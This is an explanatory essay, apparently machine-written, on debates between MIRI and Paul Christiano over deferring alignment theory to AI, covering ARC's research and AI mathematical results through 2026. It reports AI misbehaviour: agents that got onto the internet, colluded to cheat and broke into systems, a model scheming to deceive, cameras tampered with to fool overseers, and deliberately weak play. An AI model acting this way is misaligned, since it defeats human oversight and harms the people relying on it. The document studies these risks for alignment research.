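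Demski thought safety required a different kind of precision. Computer security experts look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't need to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that a rough theory could not make anyone confident in them. Demski accepted that their disagreement depended on whether a theory precise enough to build on exists.

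Shah and Demski disagreed less about timing. Shah agreed that people could learn more about ideal reasoning, and somewhat agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better, but he did not expect it to happen in time to affect real systems. Demski was pessimistic about that too, but he was even more pessimistic about managing without a theory of ideal reasoning, so he worked as if one could be developed in time.

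Two people can therefore agree about the theory's chances and still make opposite choices. As an invented example, suppose the theory has a 5% chance of being ready in time and would then guarantee success, while other research could raise the chance of success without the theory by a tenth of its current value.

| Chance of success without the theory | Gain from the theory | Gain from other research |
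|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 1% | about 5 points | 0.1 points |

Somebody who starts from 50% should do the other research, and somebody who starts from 1% should work on the theory. As Soares's diagnosis had it, the most important disagreement is about how hard alignment is without principled understanding. Evidence about whether reasoning has a simple core bears on that only indirectly.

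### Rice's formula

According to a summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and nobody had made them precise. Issa Rice tried to do so for HRAD in a forum post under a username, riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. The post reduces the claim that HRAD is the top priority in technical alignment research to

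$$A \land \bigl(B \lor (C \land D) \lor E\bigr),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or".

| Part | Claim | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Research on making machine learning safe is not promising | Deferral |
| $B$ | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI | Usefulness |
| $C$ | People can find a precise theory of rationality | Existence |
| $D$ | People can use that precise theory to help align AI | Usefulness |
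| $E$ | People can find a precise theory that predicts how any agent will behave | Existence |

If $A$ and $C$ are true and $B$, $D$ and $E$ are false, then $C \land D$ is false, so everything inside the large brackets is false, and so is the whole formula. In this case, researchers have found an elegant theory and nothing else looks promising, but the theory doesn't help with real systems. Dewey had worried about this when he suggested that a complete set of axioms might be too demanding to apply in practice.

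Of the 32 possible combinations of true and false, 19 make the formula false, and $A$ is false in 16 of those. These counts don't measure how likely each combination is, but they show how much depends on the alternatives to HRAD. If Christiano's programme or something like it will work, HRAD isn't the priority, even if there is a perfect theory to find.

$A$ is also the only part that directly concerns deferral, and it covers only the hope that another route will make the theory unnecessary or produce an aligned AI to work it out. $C$ and $E$ are about whether people can find a theory, not when. Even if $A$, $C$ and $D$ are all true, which makes the formula true, safety researchers could still leave the theory to AI developers if the developers would have to discover it anyway before they could build anything dangerous.

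The replies to the post narrowed the dispute. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was mainly working towards $E$ and expected to reach it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his comparison with statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything statistical mechanics predicts from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

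Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not think anyone could have such a theory in the critical period when very capable AI was new. Vanessa Kosoy, who also worked on alignment theory, objected that analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for $E$, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was relying on it.

A theory for building one safe agent is much less ambitious than a theory that covers every agent. Taylor had noticed that this difference was also a problem for Christiano, who wanted to turn any AI technique into an aligned one. She thought that if his approach failed, it would probably be because that is far harder than finding one good system.

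Bensinger thought the versions of the case based on $B$ and on $C \land D$ sounded roughly right. Ngo, despite his scepticism, was also excited about imprecise theories. His remaining disagreement with MIRI was largely about method, since he wanted researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

Shah's position is less clear. According to Rice's post, he denied that a precise theory exists, while Rice's wiki suggests that he mainly doubted such a theory would help. He accepted that clearer thinking directly about AI could be valuable, for example about why people might be unable to unplug a dangerous system, but he thought HRAD was too far removed from AI safety to help in that way.

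The wiki also suggests that the two sides may have had different standards for a useful theory. MIRI might be satisfied with something like Bayesian probability, which helps people understand and justify machine learning methods but doesn't specify exactly what to build. The sceptics seemed to want a theory precise enough to specify a whole AI. The two sides may therefore have disagreed about whether HRAD could succeed partly because they defined success differently.

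Rice and Manheim added to the formula the condition that AI safety matters at all, but no condition about timing. They did discuss another reason to hold back, which is that HRAD research might speed up AI development and leave less time for alignment. Dai had stopped working on decision theory partly for this reason. Demski also thought the knowledge needed for alignment could help people build more capable systems. If so, delay could be better even if everything in the formula is true.

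Kosoy's reply to Rice came closest to taking timing into account. Kosoy thought the best plan was to have a practical algorithm and a proof, or at least very strong evidence, that it was aligned. The next best was a practical algorithm modelled on an impractical one that researchers had proved to be aligned. Failing that, people should at least have rigorous models of everything that could go wrong. Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would wait for the best plan, but that in practice people would have to use whichever plan was ready when rival projects became too dangerous to ignore. On this view, even an unfinished theory is useful, and deferring the work would leave people with a worse plan at that point.

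## How did MIRI's position change after 2017?

MIRI's leaders still think people need to understand reasoning much better before building superhuman AI. They no longer expect anyone to gain that understanding in time, so since 2023 MIRI has mainly tried to persuade governments to halt the development of such AI. MIRI has not accepted Christiano's view that people could leave the theory to an aligned AI. Its two best-known researchers would now leave the work to future humans with enhanced minds.

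The machine learning programme that occupied half of MIRI's team in May 2016 did not last. MIRI announced new lines of research alongside agent foundations in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. By late 2018 Soares thought that an advanced AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making such systems robust, a view that left little reason to keep half the team on machine learning. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, left the programme out of his history of MIRI's strategies in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

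### Deconfusion

Soares and his colleagues explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that the new research aimed at deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example was infinity. When he was ten, it puzzled him that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Georg Cantor later cleared this up by treating two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off. Adding eight items to the whole numbers doesn't make a larger collection, because the new items can be paired with 0 to 7 and each original number $n$ with $n+8$. Subtracting infinity from infinity therefore has no single answer. A student can now learn this without being as clever as Cantor.

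Soares thought AI researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a task. AlphaGo would not try to take over the world even with an enormous computer, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require a correct theory of physics, because ancient hunters did it without one.

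This was a more modest aim than the exact problem statement the 2014 agenda had called for. Soares now stressed that solving MIRI's problems would not directly show anyone how to build an aligned AI, but would give future developers a clear view of what they had to do. He also wrote that theories such as logical induction were not meant to be useful for building AI systems. That partly answers Dewey, who had looked for practical successes and found none. But it left outsiders with less to check, and Soares accepted that they would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments.

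In *Embedded Agency*, which began as slides and blog posts in 2018, Demski and Scott Garrabrant reorganized the old problems around the fact that a real agent is part of its world. Such an agent has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, is smaller than the world it has to model, must reason about itself, and has parts that may work against each other. The danger from conflicting parts, which Taylor had described in her five steps, became a separate topic. MIRI's *Revisions* lists two further versions of the resulting paper in 2020.

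Vingean reflection became part of a topic called robust delegation, which also covers people handing tasks to an AI. In both cases, an agent has to rely on something that may be more intelligent than itself. If these are the same problem, people already face it when they build the first aligned AI, so they can't leave all of it to that AI as Christiano proposed. Their case might still be easier, because they need grounds for trusting only one particular system, while a theory of Vingean reflection has to cover successors that nobody has designed yet.

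Soares still thought developers could build very capable AI without any of this, much as evolution produced human intelligence. But evolution selected for genes that spread, yet humans use birth control. He worried that training would likewise produce an AI whose goals differed from the ones its developers trained it for.

In 2018 he still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough of the confusion before then. But he expected much of the work to be serial, with some insights becoming possible only after others had matured. Suppose that ten insights are necessary, each depends on the previous one, and each takes a year. A hundred researchers who start five years before the deadline will reach only the fifth. This is a good argument against waiting if people have to do the work, but it is weaker if an AI can do it, because an AI that thinks ten times as fast would need only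 a year for all ten.

### Research behind closed doors

MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", it kept results internal unless somebody made a case for releasing them.

One reason was that a better understanding of reasoning might help people build more capable AI. Soares compared two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating with a lower and an upper bound, so a number between 4 and 4.41 has a square root between 2 and 2.1. This method makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish that kind of insight. Probability theory does not classify pictures by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight a result would be.

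He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been holding back from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group. The drawbacks MIRI expected were less outside criticism and more difficulty raising money.

Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020, even though most of MIRI's research was secret at the time. The loss of outside criticism may have mattered more than any effect of secrecy on funding. The 2016 reviewers had been able to find a gap in a proof, but nobody outside MIRI could check the new work that way.

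### "Largely failed"

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work.

Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The project stopped partly because it was going too slowly to be worth continuing, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how difficult he thought alignment was. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, because MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, up from about $2 million a year at the time of the first Open Philanthropy grant.

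The failure changed MIRI's view of whether the theory could be produced in time, but MIRI still believed that people needed one. Its leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most other approaches to alignment. The failure is only indirect evidence about HRAD, which MIRI had continued separately and did not abandon in 2020. But the same leaders had chosen both projects, and in 2018 they had thought the new project would make better use of additional staff.

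Some of the public work was still going well. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world, which is a weakness of AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor uses only programs that produce every bit of its input, whereas an infra-Bayesian reasoner can also use a hypothesis about some of the bits, such as that every second bit is 0. It then prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy also hoped to apply the idea to decision theory and to reasoning about oneself. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames described agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world.

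### Would MIRI let an AI do the research?

In 2000, MIRI's founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. That assumption would have justified leaving almost everything to AI. Yudkowsky then decided that it was completely wrong, and Bourgon dates MIRI's turn to the alignment problem to around 2003.

Under the 2014 agenda, early AI systems could take over some design work if people could trust the results. By November 2021, when Yudkowsky discussed the idea in writing with Ngo and Shah, he thought even this was close to a contradiction. Ngo had suggested that an AI could do better alignment research than people without making long-term plans in the real world, so it might be safe. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky doubted that such limited systems would ever be good enough at research.

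Yudkowsky rejected this as too mild. He argued that an AI whose alignment research was good enough to save the world would be dangerous, whatever method it used, because its work was so powerful. He compared asking for a safely weak system that could do this to asking for water that isn't wet. He also argued that it wouldn't help if the AI only wrote plans and people carried them out. His example was a plan for microscopic machines that place trillions of atoms, with megabytes of instructions that no human could check.

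Ngo replied that not every general intelligence can destroy the world, since humans are general intelligences. He suggested there might be a range of capability in which an AI is a very useful researcher but not yet an overwhelming danger. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance of this. He expected the simple rules that AI systems use to become gradually more sophisticated, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change when a system began to plan. The more gradual the change, the more time people have to use AIs for research before they become too dangerous.

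Yudkowsky's example suits a plan for new technology better than the HRAD problems. A proof about agents does nothing by itself, and a computer can check every step, though not whether the theorem is about the right thing. In 2018 Soares wrote that precisely naming a problem is half the battle and that people were still confused about how to name the alignment problem. Soares's point is a better reason for MIRI's caution than Yudkowsky's example, but it supports leaving only half the work to people, who could state the problems and let an AI look for the solutions.

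In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave his reasons for expecting disaster. He argued that people could not work out the consequences of an AI's plan for a decisive act by inspecting the plan, because those consequences depend on too much of the world. He concluded that no plan would be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check beforehand. Christiano disagreed in a published reply.

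Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien found new evidence for their distrust in the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) they described AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and broke into other companies' systems. These incidents are strong evidence against letting such agents do research unsupervised, but they show less about whether people could use the agents' research if they supervised it closely and checked the results.

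### From research to a halt

MIRI's leaders had little hope left by late 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then helped change their strategy. The models impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithms. Christiano had already taken a similar possibility seriously in 2016. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about how many years away artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6.

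The public and policymakers also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. Bourgon therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless users. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it wanted the halt to last a very long time.

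MIRI still held that people must understand AI better before going ahead, but it wanted governments to provide the time to gain that understanding. Soares and Yudkowsky took the stronger view that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for example by running detailed copies of brains on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

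Relying on enhanced humans is also a form of deferral. MIRI was willing to leave the theory to better thinkers, provided that they started out with human values. But an enhanced human who went on to improve would also face the problem of successor trust. One reader objected that even the kindest person, made superintelligent and left to run for what felt like millions of years, might destroy everyone by accident. Another replied that such a mind should also be much better at avoiding mistakes.

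One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term. They wanted to use MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

MIRI also became more pessimistic about what a careful project could achieve. In 2017 Soares still hoped that people could use a limited first AI to gain time. In September 2025 MIRI argued that even if a single international project had a monopoly on advanced AI, by far the most likely result was that everyone would die. A monopoly is the most favourable case for Christiano's plan, since nobody has to hurry to stay ahead of a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a governance agenda by MIRI's researchers, found the risk acceptable in only one of the futures it compared, in which countries build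 the means to shut AI development down and then halt it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in the same month as the argument about a monopoly. Its claim, unlike its title, is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at MIRI had stated the same condition a month earlier in *The Problem*, where they called human extinction the expected outcome. The condition allows for safe superintelligence after a long halt, but neither text relied on MIRI completing its theory before then.

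MIRI's plans for 2026 were mostly about governance and communication. MIRI (2025) wanted to work out in detail how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and to support others who were warning their own audiences. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign with a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) complained that the video did not explain what superintelligence was or why it would be dangerous.

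### The theorists after MIRI

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. In the discussion under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Bensinger explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

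One reader found this hard to understand, arguing that a halt is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and that even a future generation of smarter humans would benefit from earlier research. Bensinger replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research and expected to fund more. His answer suggests that MIRI's leaders had lost confidence both in this particular theory and in finishing it before capable AI arrived, and more time would solve only the second problem.

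Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network to find money for several of the former staff, but it raised relatively little, and researchers mostly had to apply for grants on their own. Before helping the team look for a new home, one person drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that this research should be ready in case there is a period when AI can help with it. On this view, theorists should work now so that people can hand the rest to an AI later. This combines MIRI's reason for starting early with Christiano's plan.

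MIRI's researchers had disagreed about Christiano's approach before the split. While at MIRI in 2020, Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with machine learning. He also argued that an imitation-based version of amplification trains the system towards the right objective. He later joined the AI developer Anthropic.

Demski has changed his mind about part of the dispute. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, he wrote that progress in language models favoured Christiano's side in some of his arguments with Yudkowsky. Demski would have expected it to be difficult to build a system that understands and cares about people's requests as well as GPT-4 does. Yudkowsky had long distinguished between an AI that can predict what people want and one that also wants it. Demski thought there was no clear difference between the two at GPT-4's level of intelligence.

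He did not conclude that alignment was easy. He expected the difference to matter more as systems became more intelligent, and thought o1 already showed signs of scheming to deceive people. He changed his mind only about how hard it is to align systems of moderate ability. That still helps the case for deferral, because such systems could take over the research if they are good enough at it.

Demski has also kept working on successor trust. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original form of the problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Seven years later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski and two co-authors were still working out basic results.

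## How did Christiano's position change after 2017?

Christiano still thinks people can let a future aligned AI align its own successors. His view of what people must do first has changed more. In 2017 he hoped to align AI mainly by training it on human judgements. He now leads a theoretical programme on explaining what trained neural networks do, and he no longer expects that AI help will make such preparation unnecessary.

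### Handing over control

Christiano eventually ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, according to his 2021 interview with Filan. In 2017 he and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising the parts first, much as amplification would. But neither success tested the method on work that people can't judge, since they could still evaluate a backflip or a summary.

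In a 2018 interview, Christiano described how people might gradually hand over the judging as well. AI systems that people already trusted would predict what a person would have said about newer systems. He imagined people giving their last input in 2042. The AI they trusted that year would not have been trained on the events of 2043, so it would have to be reliable enough to help train its replacement. His plan therefore included the problem of successor trust, though each system would have to deal only with the next one.

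Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that if an AI built another AI that wanted to destroy everything, "that's the AI's fault. That's not my job." He argued that the first AI would be smarter than people and know more about the situation, so human work done in advance was less likely to make the difference. He also thought it helped to divide problems up, as one might separate building a safe AI from managing the waste of a nuclear reactor that the AI designs. He wanted to leave later generations, by which he mostly meant AIs, in about as good a position as people were in. They might not need to solve the problem, since they could agree not to build anything more dangerous.

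That standard is lower than the one in his Arbital essay, where he argued that a good reasoner would probably handle its successors correctly. Being as well placed as people are now may not be enough, because the risks add up if every generation has to align the next. Christiano could reply that each generation would be better at the task than the last.

He also thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve alignment completely on paper, and guessed that MIRI would put the chance close to zero. In his experience, most cleanly stated problems about algorithms turn out to be impossible or are solved within years, and few stay open after a decade of serious work. MIRI's lack of progress therefore didn't discourage him much.

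### When the camera is wrong

In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment. Its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is about the problem of how to train an AI to tell people what it knows. The report describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen whatever has really happened. The AI has to take this into account to predict the picture, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

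The obvious method is to ask the AI questions and reward correct answers, which people can do only when they know the truth themselves. Suppose they train the AI on 1,000 cases in which they can tell whether a diamond is still in its vault. An AI that reports what it knows gets all 1,000 right, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the screen would say, so the training scores cannot show which kind people have. If a thief later takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera, the first AI will report the theft and the second will say that the diamond is safe.

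*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Soares and Fallenstein had raised a similar problem in 2014, using the example of an agent meant to produce diamond. ARC's version concerned a network whose model of the world nobody had designed.

Amplification did not solve this. In 2022 Christiano wrote that most known training methods seemed to work only for questions people could answer with much more computing power. But gradient descent might find opaque models of the world more efficiently than any automated version of human science could. A competitive AI would then understand things that even a large team of people and AI assistants did not.

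ARC therefore looked for methods that would work in the worst case. If nobody can predict whether training will produce an AI that reports what it knows, a method is safe only if it still works when training produces one that doesn't. Christiano didn't consider the worst case especially likely, and he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases. The report presented many possible approaches but no solution.

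### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that developers could build valuable products without solving alignment. He disagreed about how much AI could help before it became catastrophically dangerous.

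Christiano expected AI systems to improve AI by doing research much as people do, so he saw no sudden threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself. AI systems would suggest ideas, find faults in them and propose changes, and they would do this on a small scale well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up work on alignment. He had told Filan that going from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human work obsolete would probably take one to five years. He thought Yudkowsky might expect more like a month, which would leave very little time to use AI's help with alignment.

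Yudkowsky also argued that people could not check an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano replied that in almost every field it is much easier to check a result than to produce one. That reply is good for proofs and experiments but weaker for the problem in ARC's own report, where the AI knows something relevant that people can't see.

Christiano conceded that faster research doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it is not obvious why AIs would. He also withdrew his claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood much of the world better than people do. A commenter had objected that making human contributions obsolete was a high bar, and Christiano agreed that people would probably still have something to add.

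Christiano thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Its failure to find a formula for corrigibility, for example, was therefore little evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. By the same reasoning, MIRI's slow progress on HRAD is little evidence of how hard HRAD is.

One of Christiano's objections applied directly to HRAD. Yudkowsky expected AIs to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, a subject MIRI had studied as part of decision theory. Christiano thought early advanced AIs would be too messy for that and would have to judge other systems, and themselves, by their behavior, using the same kinds of tools people use. He accused Yudkowsky of repeatedly identifying considerations that matter in the long run and then asserting without argument that they matter soon. Christiano was still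 making the case for deferral that he had first made about successors eight years earlier.

### Heuristic arguments

Later in 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They wanted a formal account of heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. Someone making such an argument treats quantities as unrelated until given a reason to think otherwise.

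Suppose someone wants to know how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 has three (2 × 2 × 3). With no other information, one can presume that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd count, independently of the others. The first estimate is then 500.

Now suppose the person works out the answer for the numbers from 1 to 20 and finds that only 8 of them qualify. Someone who treats these 20 as typical will change the estimate to 40%, or 400 numbers. The heuristic argument corrects only the part that has been checked, and keeps the presumption for the other 980:

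$$8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 980 = 498.$$

The true figure is 493. The presumption can also be badly wrong. For square numbers, the answer would be 100%, because every prime factor of a square occurs an even number of times. Pointing this out is a further heuristic argument, and a good method must be able to use it.

The example is adapted from Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by the researcher Mike Winer. ARC's rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. It wants to apply the rule to neural networks because a deceptive AI might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. By studying how a network computes its outputs, ARC hopes to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate.

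The clearest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Christiano, estimated the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. The usual method is to feed in many random inputs and average the outputs. Wu and colleagues instead calculated the distribution of the inputs and how each layer changes it.

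A single unit shows why this can save work. Suppose the unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and its inputs follow the standard bell curve. Its average output is exactly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40,$$

whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a whole network the units' outputs are related to each other, so the method also has to keep track of those relations, at least approximately.

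If each layer has $n$ units, one run through a layer takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, for a total of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For 256 units and an error of 0.001, that is 256 million steps instead of 66 billion, ignoring constant factors. In experiments on networks of this width with four hidden layers, the new method's squared error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller for the same amount of computing. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which matters for catastrophes that testers may never see.

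A network with random weights has no learned structure. For a trained network, the estimator also needs a description of the structure that training created. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

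David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became very sceptical of the plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) points out that some facts have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A method has to accept these facts as given, but it might then also accept "the model always behaves nicely when asked" without explanation, and a deceptive AI would pass.

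A researcher who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, replied in 2026 that ARC now wanted to explain everything about the network's own computation. ARC would take only facts about the outside world from data, and would prefer simple ones. The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model, so it would not count as simple. This answers the objection more clearly than before, but makes the task more ambitious.

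### How close is this to HRAD?

ARC's programme is partly a return to logical uncertainty. A network's average output follows from its weights, so someone who has the weights but doesn't know the average is like the person with the blueprint of the Rube Goldberg machine. Like MIRI, ARC starts with cases simple enough to analyse mathematically and hopes to reach realistic ones later.

However, the two programmes use different evidence. If a program has output 0, 1 or 2 in every case so far, a logical inductor can assign high probability to it always doing so. ARC forbids that inference about a network, because a deceptive AI could exploit it.

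MIRI also wanted people to understand good reasoning in general. ARC wants an explanation of one particular network, and expects gradient descent to find it. The explanation might be as large as the network, and no person could read it. Christiano told a commenter that the word "trying" would never appear in the explanation's output. If a chess program deliberately played badly in some positions, the explanation would only produce a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning from those positions.

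MIRI and Christiano also differ on how much computation a method may require. MIRI would at first have accepted a description of an agent far too slow to run, whereas Christiano is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. But neither an ARC explanation nor a complete HRAD theory would specify what the AI should aim for, which Winer considered the most neglected part of the agenda.

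Winer's account also suggests a limit on deferral. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying them after training might be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure while training creates it. If that is necessary, people will need the method before they train the AI they are worried about, so they could defer inventing it only to an earlier AI.

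### What he kept and what he changed

In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By August 2026 he was back at ARC as executive director and worked at the centre one day a week.

Christiano kept his view of successor systems, writing in his 2026 reply to Matolcsi that nothing guarantees that an aligned AI will align the systems it builds. ARC would help automated researchers as it helps human ones, by developing techniques they can use. He also stood by his 2016 prediction that advanced AI could come from large neural networks and known training methods. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he called his 2016 essay a good description of 2026.

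Christiano became more cautious about leaving alignment research to AI. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If they did, he expected people to gain months or years by slowing down, though probably less than four years, and he expected that time to be chaotic. AI would speed up research, but its conceptual work might still be "slop" that only looks good, and people might not understand its solutions quickly enough to rely on them. He concluded that AI would help, but "not enough to make our preparation irrelevant".

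Christiano also doubted that failures would show people what to do. An AI that hacks a company to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability, so seeing the first might not teach anyone how to prevent the second. Dewey had hoped in 2017 that researchers could turn to theory once weaker systems started to fail.

Christiano estimates that ARC has only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He is very confident that explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it is less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. He thinks the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and that if ARC fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

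Christiano most clearly changed his mind about how to balance inventing methods with understanding AI. He wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work. This brings him closer to MIRI's earlier objection to building systems nobody understands. But he was writing about the neural networks people already train, and he left only a small share of the effort for fundamentally new methods, apparently including ARC's.

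Christiano mentioned neither decision theory nor amplification in *Returning to ARC*. It is therefore unclear whether he still expects work on decision theory to help only a little. He may have given up on amplification, or he may count it among the existing methods that could break down.

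## Has AI become able to do the work that was to be deferred?

Leaving HRAD to an aligned AI works only if the AI can do the theory, people have good reason to trust its answers, and it exists early enough for the answers to matter. By December 2026 AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They were much less reliable at open-ended research, and their developers often couldn't tell whether a system behaved well because it shared their aims or because it expected a reward.

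### Theorems people had already stated

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. Most computer scientists think no efficient program can solve those problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

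On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude. A subspace is invariant under a transformation if the transformation never moves a vector out of it. In finite dimensions, a linear transformation of complex vectors always has an invariant line. Even a quarter-turn of the plane, which moves every real line through the origin, has one once complex numbers are allowed:

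$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-i\end{pmatrix}=i\begin{pmatrix}1\\-i\end{pmatrix}.$$

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed a transformation that has no such subspace. Two specialists had announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew the claim within days, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

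Claude had help from one of OpenAI's October results, which answered a weaker question. It read a construction from that result nine days before it found the proof. OpenAI had kept the building blocks of its transformation separate, whereas Claude linked copies of one block through small disturbances.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI could do the mathematical part of HRAD, but they don't show that it has started doing so. None of the famous AI results of 2026 is about logical uncertainty, decision theory or successor trust, though some of the less famous of OpenAI's 372 results may be relevant.

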